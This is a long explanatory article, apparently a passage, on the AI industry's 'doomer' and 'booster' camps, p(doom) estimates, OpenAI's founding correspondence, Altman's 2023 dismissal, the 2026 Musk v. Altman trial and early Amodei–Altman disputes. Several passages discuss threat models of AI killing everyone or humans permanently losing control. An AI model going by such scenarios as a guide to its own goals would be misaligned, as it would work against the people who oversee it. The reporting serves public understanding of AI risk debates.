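# The boom and doom camps in the AI industry, and the personal rivalries behind the public debate on AI risk

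## The two camps, their names and the people in them

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the people who build, fund and study artificial intelligence have argued in public about how dangerous it is and how fast to build it. Journalists usually describe the argument as a fight between two camps. The doom camp believes there is a serious risk that advanced AI will kill everyone or that humans will permanently lose control of the future. The boom camp believes companies should build AI fast because the benefits are so large, or the dangers so small. Several of the best-known speakers run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these competitors used to work together.

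*Doomers and boosters* (2026), a who's who by the news agency AFP that eNCA published in September 2026, lists among the doomers Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; and Max Tegmark, the physicist whose Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. It also lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist further from the industry, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The accelerationists include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. They also include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio but thinks their warnings are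 overblown. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI form a cautious middle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speaks of the dangers while his company accelerates.

People grouped in the same camp can hold very different positions. Yudkowsky wants AI development stopped, while Amodei develops AI for a living, which is why Amodei's critics call him a hypocrite. Huang sells the chips, while LeCun has a scientific objection about what current models can do. Elon Musk fits neither camp. He backed OpenAI at its founding partly because he feared what Google would do with AI, and he later signed the pause letter, but by February 2024, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he was racing to get his own model, Grok, to users.

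### Who calls whom what

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, chose the name themselves. A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. Forbes eventually identified him as Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing an AI catastrophe. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave a "physics-first" account of the movement's beliefs in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Andreessen and Tan took an interest, and some sympathisers added "e/acc" to their display names. The accelerationists called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, and "apocalyptoids".

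The best-known statement of the creed is Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and lists the accounts of Jezos and bayeslord first among his patron saints. He argues for fast AI on the grounds that it could prevent deaths from causes such as disease and car crashes. If AI would save those people, then whoever slows it down lets them die, which he calls "a form of murder". This assumes that faster AI will not kill more people than it saves, which the doom camp denies. Andreessen does not argue the point. He lists "existential risk" with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as names for a single campaign that he says has demoralised society for sixty years. He therefore treats researchers worried about biased software and researchers worried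 about extinction as the same enemy.

Accelerationists also believe people alive now have a moral duty to future generations to speed up AI research, as Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains. Effective altruists who fear AI appeal to future generations too, but conclude the opposite.

"Boomer" was in print by November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reporters needed a quick way to explain why. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* contrasted "doomers", who see an existential risk and want stricter regulation, with "boomers", who play down that risk and talk about progress. Helfrich used the same two terms in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*. In the same week, Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, called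 the two sides accelerationists and doomers, and described Andreessen as furious at the doomers. Three years later, an AFP headline used "booster", which means the same as "boomer" without the pun on age.

The Economist also noticed that the split followed commercial lines. In late 2023 the doomers tended to be rich early movers who kept their models proprietary. The boomers tended to be smaller firms that were catching up and liked open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. That fairly described part of the field at the time, though the magazine made an exception for Meta, a giant that gave its model away. The pattern fits the 2026 list less well, because Huang is one of the loudest advocates of speed and Nvidia is not a small firm trying to catch up.

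"Doomer" is used mostly by opponents. *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people who fit the description seem to use the word for themselves less often than outsiders use it for them. It also links the word to younger people's mockery of baby boomers, and advises care with labels that people did not choose for themselves. The post acknowledges that people who fit the description may also use the word less because friends who share a belief don't need a name for it.

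Critics reply that they need some name for these people, and the obvious alternative, "AI safety", no longer works. The term once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. By June 2024 everyone in the industry claimed to support AI safety, and Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the term to "election integrity", a phrase whose meaning depends on who is talking. Meanwhile, "doomer" has become somewhat less insulting. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews with Hinton, Bengio and others, uses it simply to describe a small, influential community of researchers and policy experts.

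### People who want neither name

Both camps believe that AI is enormously powerful. Axios noted this in early 2024, and its technology editor, Scott Rosenberg, remarked that the belief is self-serving because it puts its holders' own work at the centre of the universe. Many critics reject the belief, or at least refuse to let it set the agenda.

Other accounts of the debate include them. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published the week of the pause letter, separates worries about killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* groups people by motive. Some fear a catastrophe in the far future, some are alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes do now, and some are driven by revenue or national security.

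People who put present harms first argue that extreme warnings draw attention away from those harms. One of the two Semafor writers made this case in March 2023, saying that the most extreme warnings came from a small group, many of them effective altruists, and that money from very wealthy donors gave the warnings outsized prominence in Silicon Valley and in politics. Meanwhile, little attention went to the badly treated workers who label training data, the victims of fake pornography and the artists whose work companies had used without permission. The writer added that labs had begun to publish less about their models in the name of safety, which made it harder for outsiders to check them for ordinary faults. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly said the pause letter "distracts from the real issues". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford challenged the vocabulary,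 and Axios reports that her "catastrophic risks to society" include misinformation, bias, lost privacy and disruption at work.

This argument shows that attention is limited and that money steers it, but not whether the larger danger is real, since a true warning can crowd out other news as easily as a false one. The other Semafor writer said that if machines are about to surpass and displace people, every other concern is secondary, but in March 2023 he saw no specific evidence that they were. The two sides disagree mostly about whether machines will soon do this, rather than about how much they care about data labellers.

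Narayanan and Kapoor made their own forecast in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They argue that new methods become products, and products change workplaces, only as fast as organisations, laws and habits can adapt, which has historically taken decades. On that view, society has time to notice and fix faults, and drastic measures aimed at a hypothetical superintelligence could do harm by concentrating control over AI in a few hands. A doomer's best reply is that a system able to act on its own might not depend on anyone adopting it. Better models alone don't settle this disagreement, because the essay is mainly about how fast the world adopts AI and who stays in control of it.

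It is harder to say how many people hold the view. In *The Majority AI View*, Dash (2025) reports that virtually all the engineers and product managers he talks to want AI treated as a normal technology. He says they find it useful but absurdly oversold, and keep quiet because they fear for their careers. But he ran no survey, and a writer known for a view tends to hear it from his friends. His essay does bring out that far more of the public argument comes from founders and investors than from the people they employ.

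### What a p(doom) measures

People in the debate often sum up their fear in one number, p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which is anything that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". That covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but are permanently stuck in a far worse condition. They note that p(doom) typically refers to something narrower, human extinction within this century. A conditional version refers to the chance of extinction if AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives.

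A speaker's figure depends heavily on which definition they use. Suppose a researcher gives such AI a 40% chance of arriving this century, and a 25% chance of killing everyone if it does. Her overall figure is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. A colleague is certain that it will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone, so his overall figure is also 10%, but her conditional figure is two and a half times his. Either person's figures would be higher if they also counted futures in which people survive but are not in control.

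Published views on whether AI will destroy humanity range from dismissal to near certainty. Amodei has put the chance at 10% to 25%, a figure that Axios quoted in February 2024 without a time limit or a condition. Yudkowsky is nearly certain, subject to the condition in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that Huang called the extinction warning nonsense.

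Two people who agree on the probability that AI ends humanity may still favor different policies. Growiec and Prettner model a planner who weighs fast growth under AI against the chance of extinction. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner pays a lot to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and may prefer not to build the technology at all if some risk is bound to remain. If wellbeing can instead grow without limit as people get richer, the expected gains from abundance can outweigh the expected loss from extinction, although the planner would still pay a remarkable amount to improve the odds. The probability of extinction can be the same in both cases, but the good outcome is better in the second. Somebody who reads Andreessen's manifesto next to Yudkowsky's warnings may suspect that the two men disagree partly about how good that outcome could be.

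### Opinion and hostility

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of polarisation that the phrase "AI wars" conflates, and either can grow without the other. Positional polarisation is when people's opinions on a question cluster at two distant points. Affective polarisation is when members of two groups dislike and distrust each other, regardless of how far apart their opinions are.

Amodei and Altman, for example, both signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement from the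 same day, notes that Meta was missing. Yet Amodei had left OpenAI because he felt that the company under Altman did not take the technology's dangers seriously enough, and he had built a direct competitor. Because both men think AI could kill everyone, they have, if anything, more reason to care which of them is in charge of it.

Bayeslord, one of the founders of e/acc, agreed with a good part of his opponents' programme but still wanted them to lose. In a post quoted by The New Atlantis, he complained about people who said the movement opposed alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. He called the research valuable, but also said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

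### Six people on two scales

The word "camp" also conflates the question of how powerful AI will become with the question of how fast anyone should build it. The two open letters of spring 2023 had already separated these questions. The March letter called for a pause, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign it, as Semafor noted. The one-sentence May letter warned of danger without calling for a slowdown. Altman signed it, and none of the companies behind it paused its own work, The Economist observed.

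Dated statements by six people give rough positions on both scales.

| Person | How powerful AI will become | How fast to build it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | Enough to wipe out humanity | Stop |
| Amodei | Enough to wipe out humanity or make life far better | Build, with caution |
| Altman | Enough to wipe out humanity, though probably a great good | Build quickly, with guardrails |
| Huang | Equal to people on any test within years | Full speed |
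| LeCun | Well short of people with present methods | Fast, with light rules |
| Gebru | Much less than the companies advertise | Slower, under outside control |

Yudkowsky's entry is based on his March 2023 article in TIME, where he wrote that the danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". When Amodei gave his estimate of 10% to 25%, he added that if the worst didn't happen, things would go "really, really great". He had by then raised $7.3 billion to build the technology. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and asked for rules, while OpenAI kept launching products. As of September 2026, eNCA still described him as doing both.

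Huang dismisses the danger of AI but made a large claim about its power at a Stanford forum in March 2024, when he said that within five years it could do well on any test people set it. LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the models of the day were less intelligent than a cat. His low estimate of AI's power applies to the present approach, and he expects machines to overtake people at some point by other methods. On speed, The Economist counted him in November 2023 among those who wanted less restrictive regulation.

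Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who studies the harms the industry does, fits neither camp well. She called the e/acc founders "absolutely bonkers" when they appeared in 2022, but in March 2023 she and three co-authors also criticized the pause letter. They argued that the letter's "powerful digital minds" are imaginary and that the actual problem is what companies do to workers and the public. They wanted regulation that would force companies to be open about their systems and answer for the results. They also rejected the idea that the only choice left was how fast to go, so her place on the second scale is approximate, and she might well dispute it.

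A single line from doom to boom doesn't describe the debate well, because people who expect AI to be more powerful don't always want to develop it more slowly. Yudkowsky and Huang both expect a great deal of AI, but Yudkowsky wants to slow it down and Huang wants to move fast. LeCun and Gebru both think the companies oversell what they have, but Gebru wants AI restrained and LeCun does not. These placements are judgements based on a handful of remarks, and Huang's in particular is debatable. Even if he expects less of AI than suggested here, Gebru still doesn't fit the line, because she expects little of AI and wants it restrained anyway.

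People also move between the camps, which ITPro Today described as fluid even in 2023. The most striking move is Yudkowsky's. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, around 1998 he declared "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" to be the provisional meaning of life. He thought the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own, would solve the world's problems. A few years later he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. He still expected AI to be as powerful as he had at first, but he went from wanting it developed as fast as possible to wanting it developed as slowly as possible.

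## Altman against Musk and against his own board, 2015 to 2026

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 with nine other people. Its board later fired Altman, who returned within days. By the spring of 2026, Musk and Altman were each telling a court in Oakland, California, that the other had tried to take OpenAI for himself. The lawsuit has made many of the founders' emails to one another public. OpenAI published some of them in 2024 while defending itself, so it presumably chose the ones that hurt Musk most. But the founders wrote most of the emails years before the lawsuit, so they weren't writing them to win it.

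### A lab to beat Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence.

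Altman's argument needs two premises, that nobody can stop the technology and that it matters a great deal who gets it first. Anyone who accepts both has a reason to build AI, and the more dangerous they think it is, the stronger that reason gets. The argument also works for anyone who distrusts whoever is ahead, so people could later use it against OpenAI as easily as Altman had used it against Google.

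In June, Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should govern the lab, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". By November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk agreed with most of this but thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. He also wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others didn't give, and eventually gave about $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

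Musk traces his fear of Google to a quarrel with its co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "speciesist", someone who cares more about humans than about an AI that might be sentient. Musk has told this story often. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he repeated it under oath in April 2026 and added that OpenAI would not exist without that remark. The story is his account of a private conversation, and by then it was also useful to his lawsuit. His early emails are evidence that he feared Google, but they don't confirm the quarrel. In February 2016 he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) likewise says that he and Altman started OpenAI largely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable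 as people at most things, before Google and Demis Hassabis could.

Hassabis's lab seems to have treated OpenAI as a rival from the first day. On 11 December 2015, hours before the public announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to the whole team, and proposed raising everyone's pay. That afternoon Musk congratulated the staff, telling them that much larger organisations outgunned them but "we have right on our side". The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding salary. The rivalry therefore involved both hiring and moral claims seven years before ChatGPT, when nobody was yet called a boomer.

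The founders were also less committed to openness than OpenAI's name suggests. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk and the others that it would make sense to share less as the lab got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that sharing the science in the meantime was mainly good for recruiting. Musk answered "Yup", but ten years later his lawyers argued that OpenAI had betrayed its commitment to open source.

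### The fight for control in 2017

The nonprofit soon ran short of money. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that the size of the available computers limited what AI researchers could discover, and that building AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. The next day Greg Brockman, another co-founder, noted after a meeting that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In August an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

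They spent the next six weeks arguing over terms. OpenAI (2024), a timeline of the dispute with emails, says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, reported that he was firm on owning between 50% and 60%. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Musk's own email about the board is less extreme than OpenAI's account. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and sketched a board of up to sixteen on which he would eventually have a quarter of the influence. The dispute was therefore partly over whether to believe that he would give up control.

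Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk absolute control. On 20 September they told him that he had shown during the talks how much such control meant to him, and that he might keep it as the company got close to AGI, whatever his current intentions. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they refused to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They offered to give up their own shares and control if that would persuade him to stay.

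The same letter asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since the reasons he gave kept changing. It also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, and said it had been impossible to trust his judgement fully. The letter was self-critical too, about letting the prospect of a financial return a few years away drive decisions.

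Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was just a fool paying for them to create a startup. He told them they could do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Zilis noted that Altman had admitted losing a lot of Brockman's and Sutskever's trust.

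By January 2018 Musk was telling his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". According to OpenAI, he wanted to fold it into his car company, Tesla, which could give it a billion-dollar budget. Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead. He also wanted to keep what he called the moral high ground by trying to stay a nonprofit and putting more work into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Musk left the board in February, publicly citing a conflict with Tesla's own AI work. At the 2026 trial, Altman said Musk had left because he no longer believed OpenAI could succeed (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That fits a December 2018 email in which Musk put the chance of OpenAI mattering next to DeepMind at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped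 returns in March 2019. It says it offered Musk shares more than once and that he turned them down.

The founders in this correspondence all thought AGI might come soon and could be catastrophic in the wrong hands, and none of them took the boom camp's side. They fell out over who could be trusted with it. The question was urgent because whoever could raise billions of dollars would have a strong claim to be in charge.

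### Why the board fired Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It didn't elaborate. Brockman, then the company's president, resigned in solidarity. More than 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman had his job back and the company was replacing most of the board.

Because the directors had explained so little, reporters and commentators speculated that doomers on the board had tried to stop a boomer. The conclusion was easy to draw because Altman was known for releasing products quickly and some of the directors had ties to effective altruism. Helfrich, who set out this account that week, also pointed out that it was speculation and that the board's silence had encouraged it.

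The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for the new board and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the old directors fired him because of a breakdown of trust between them and Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also concluded that his conduct had not required them to remove him. The summary deserves some suspicion because OpenAI wrote it and had good reason to want the matter closed.

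Several of the people involved later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in video testimony that a starting point was Sutskever bringing his concerns to her. She said there was no single cause, only a "pattern of behavior" about Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing Altman of setting executives against one another. Newsday reports that Sutskever, who helped carry out the firing, later regretted his part in it.

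Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had deceived senior leaders and sown distrust among them. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she said the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the crisis, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

The testimony of another director, Tasha McCauley, best supports the two-camp account. She said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and increasingly doubted that the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). For her, honesty and safety were connected. The founders had planned for the board to decide whether a dangerous technology could be released, and it could not do that if the chief executive controlled what it knew.

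Altman denied the charge. He told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy, DW reports.

Most of these witnesses had some reason to think badly of Altman. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he came back, and Sutskever and Murati had since founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever wrote his memo while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, and he had raised milder doubts directly with Altman in 2017, so later rivalries can't easily explain all of that. The witnesses may also have said less about safety in 2026 than they would have elsewhere, because the judge had told the lawyers to keep broader questions about AI out of the case.

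The division into two camps describes the people involved better than it describes Altman's dismissal. Some of the directors did worry about catastrophe, but Altman had also professed that worry when he signed the statement on extinction risk six months earlier. Nine in ten employees threatened to leave over his dismissal, and it is unlikely that all of them were accelerationists. Dario Amodei also distrusted OpenAI's leadership when he left in 2020. The directors themselves described a failure of governance, and the fear of AI mainly explains why they thought that failure was serious enough to fire Altman.

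### Musk v. Altman in court

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that suit, and filed a broader one in federal court in August. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, and Musk's own lawyers narrowed it over the following twenty months, and he gave up his fraud claims a few days before the trial. That left two claims against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. Musk accused them of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had taken donations for a public purpose and then used the organisation for something else, and of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had made themselves rich by doing so. He also accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, of helping them.

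Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though some reports put the figure at $134 billion. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled. OpenAI had reorganised that company in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit held about a quarter of the shares.

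Musk testified first and argued that "it's not OK to steal a charity." His lawyers said the founders had turned the nonprofit into a shell by moving its staff and intellectual property into the business. Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep the organisation a nonprofit for ever, that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, and that he had supported a for-profit arm himself. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never told him the company's investments in OpenAI broke any commitment.

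Altman said Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and left when he couldn't get it. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he said Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted that control to pass to his children after his death. Altman told jurors that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Musk's side accused Altman of seeking much the same control, which both men had named as a danger in 2015.

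Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep the dangers of AI out of her courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers before the jurors arrived, as SecurityWeek reports. Musk still testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. His lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to explain why AI was dangerous enough to worry about, but the judge barred him from discussing human extinction. When Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, said that everyone could die as a result of AI, she pointed out the irony that Musk was building a company in the same field, according to TechRadar.

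Her limit made legal sense because a donor can enforce a charitable promise, if there was one, whether or not AI is dangerous. But the trial could never have settled who was right about AI, although many people followed it as a contest over that question.

The trial didn't settle whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, either. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Their verdict was advisory and did not bind the judge, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. The Decoder (2026) notes that the verdict form contained only questions about timing, so the jurors never ruled on the allegations themselves. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical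 attempt to sabotage a competitor", a remark quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

A decision on the merits would have had to start with whether the founders' exchanges with Musk created a charitable trust. The emails contain evidence for both sides. The founders' draft announcement of December 2015 called OpenAI a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", and in September 2017 Musk made his funding conditional on their commitment to stay. But he had also suggested an ordinary company before the launch, and two years later he had a public benefit corporation registered as OpenAI's next form. Most legal analysts thought during the trial that his case was weak, a view quoted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

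Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and said she had given people a licence to loot charities as long as they kept quiet about it for a few years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). She had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. No appeals court appears to have ruled yet. Even if Musk won an appeal, he would most likely get only the chance to argue the merits of his case.

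### What Musk was after

Musk's defenders can point out that he worried about AI long before he had an AI company to promote. In April 2016 a reporter asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, who had called his fears "hysterical". Musk answered that powerful technologies can do both good and harm and that no single company or person should control AI, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." He also said in court that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, although Savitt asked whether anybody else had described the meeting that way. He gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and took no shares. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to its nonprofit instead of to him.

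Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Musk promised the damages to the nonprofit only weeks before the trial, and a judgment that broke up OpenAI would have helped his own company whoever received the money. His gifts are better evidence because he made them when he had little to gain. The 2016 emails are also good evidence, because outsiders were unlikely to read them and they describe the same fear he described on the stand ten years later.

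OpenAI's case against Musk begins in 2017, when he asked for a majority of the shares and the role of chief executive. When the company first published his emails, in March 2024, it complained that he had told the founders they would fail, "started a competitor, and then sued us", Fortune (2024) reported. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes Altman as saying in December 2024, "He's a competitor and we're doing well."

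The competitor was xAI, which Musk was launching when he signed the pause letter of March 2023, according to *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. OpenAI's timeline also puts the start of xAI in March 2023, although Musk didn't announce it until July. He seems to have been calling for a pause and founding a lab at the same time, not one after the other as people often say. A pause would have delayed OpenAI and Google by six months, but it would have delayed xAI very little because xAI had no model yet. Musk therefore stood to gain from the letter, but that doesn't show why he signed it, and Russell signed it without a company to launch.

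Altman's 2015 argument can also be used to defend Musk's founding of xAI. If nobody can stop AI, and the people in the lead can't be trusted with it, someone who fears it would start another lab, as Musk and Altman did in response to Google when they founded OpenAI. Anyone who accepts fear as an honest motive for founding OpenAI can't treat the founding of xAI as proof of bad faith.

But the defence doesn't fit Musk's testimony. He said the people building AGI must be free of any need to make a profit. When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, he replied that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. He later acknowledged that xAI is also a for-profit company, which by his own rule means it can't be safe either, and he didn't explain the contradiction. When Savitt mentioned "safety cards", the documents in which a lab describes a model's capabilities and risks, Musk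 asked why it would be a card, although his own company publishes them. He also had to answer for calling members of OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

Other evidence concerned Musk's actions toward OpenAI as a business, including the $97.4 billion bid he led to buy it in 2025. He admitted on the stand that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally do this. OpenAI's lawyers also raised his opposition to state regulation of AI, which fits poorly with his claim that he has been warning governments since 2015.

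Axios summarized Savitt's questioning as suggesting that Musk grew more concerned about safety "whenever someone else had the wheel". That fits the record fairly well. Musk was alarmed by DeepMind in 2016, wanted to run OpenAI himself in 2017, and sued it after it had taken the lead. His concern could still have been sincere. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone may also believe that he is the only person fit to build it, and the second belief would make him behave much like a competitor.

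Concern for safety explains Musk's beliefs better than it explains his lawsuit. The jury's narrow finding means that he knew or should have known about the conduct he complained of by about the middle of 2021, before ChatGPT or xAI existed. He sued in 2024, when OpenAI led the industry and he was trying to catch up. He says that Altman and Brockman deceived him and that he understood too late, and twelve former employees did tell the court in 2025 that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. But the jury rejected his account of the timing, and without it, it is difficult to see what had changed by 2024 other than OpenAI's success and his own entry into the market.

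Musk's company xAI filed a separate suit accusing OpenAI of getting a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal trade secrets. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced any theft, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

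## Amodei and Altman, from colleagues to competitors

Dario Amodei turned down an offer to help found OpenAI in 2015, joined in mid-2016, and left at the end of 2020 to start what became its main competitor. For most of his time at OpenAI, he argued with Altman and Brockman about how to run the lab, whereas Musk and Altman fell out over who would own it.

Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, reconstructed many of these disputes in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, few of whom she names. They told her that the same people had serious disagreements over AI policy and fought over job titles.

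### Selling AI to governments

The first argument took place in early 2016 in a San Francisco group house. Amodei lived there with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most bullish expectations, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman thought they wanted to keep the public uninformed, and later saw this as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. But by then Amodei was warning the public about AI more loudly than almost anyone, so either he had changed his mind or Brockman had misread him.

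In the autumn of 2017, Page Hedley, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired, gave a presentation to OpenAI's leaders. Hedley proposed that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually act as an intermediary between them and the US government. The aim was something like an international regime for advanced AI.

OpenAI was short of money, and Brockman proposed raising some by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting, according to Hagey.

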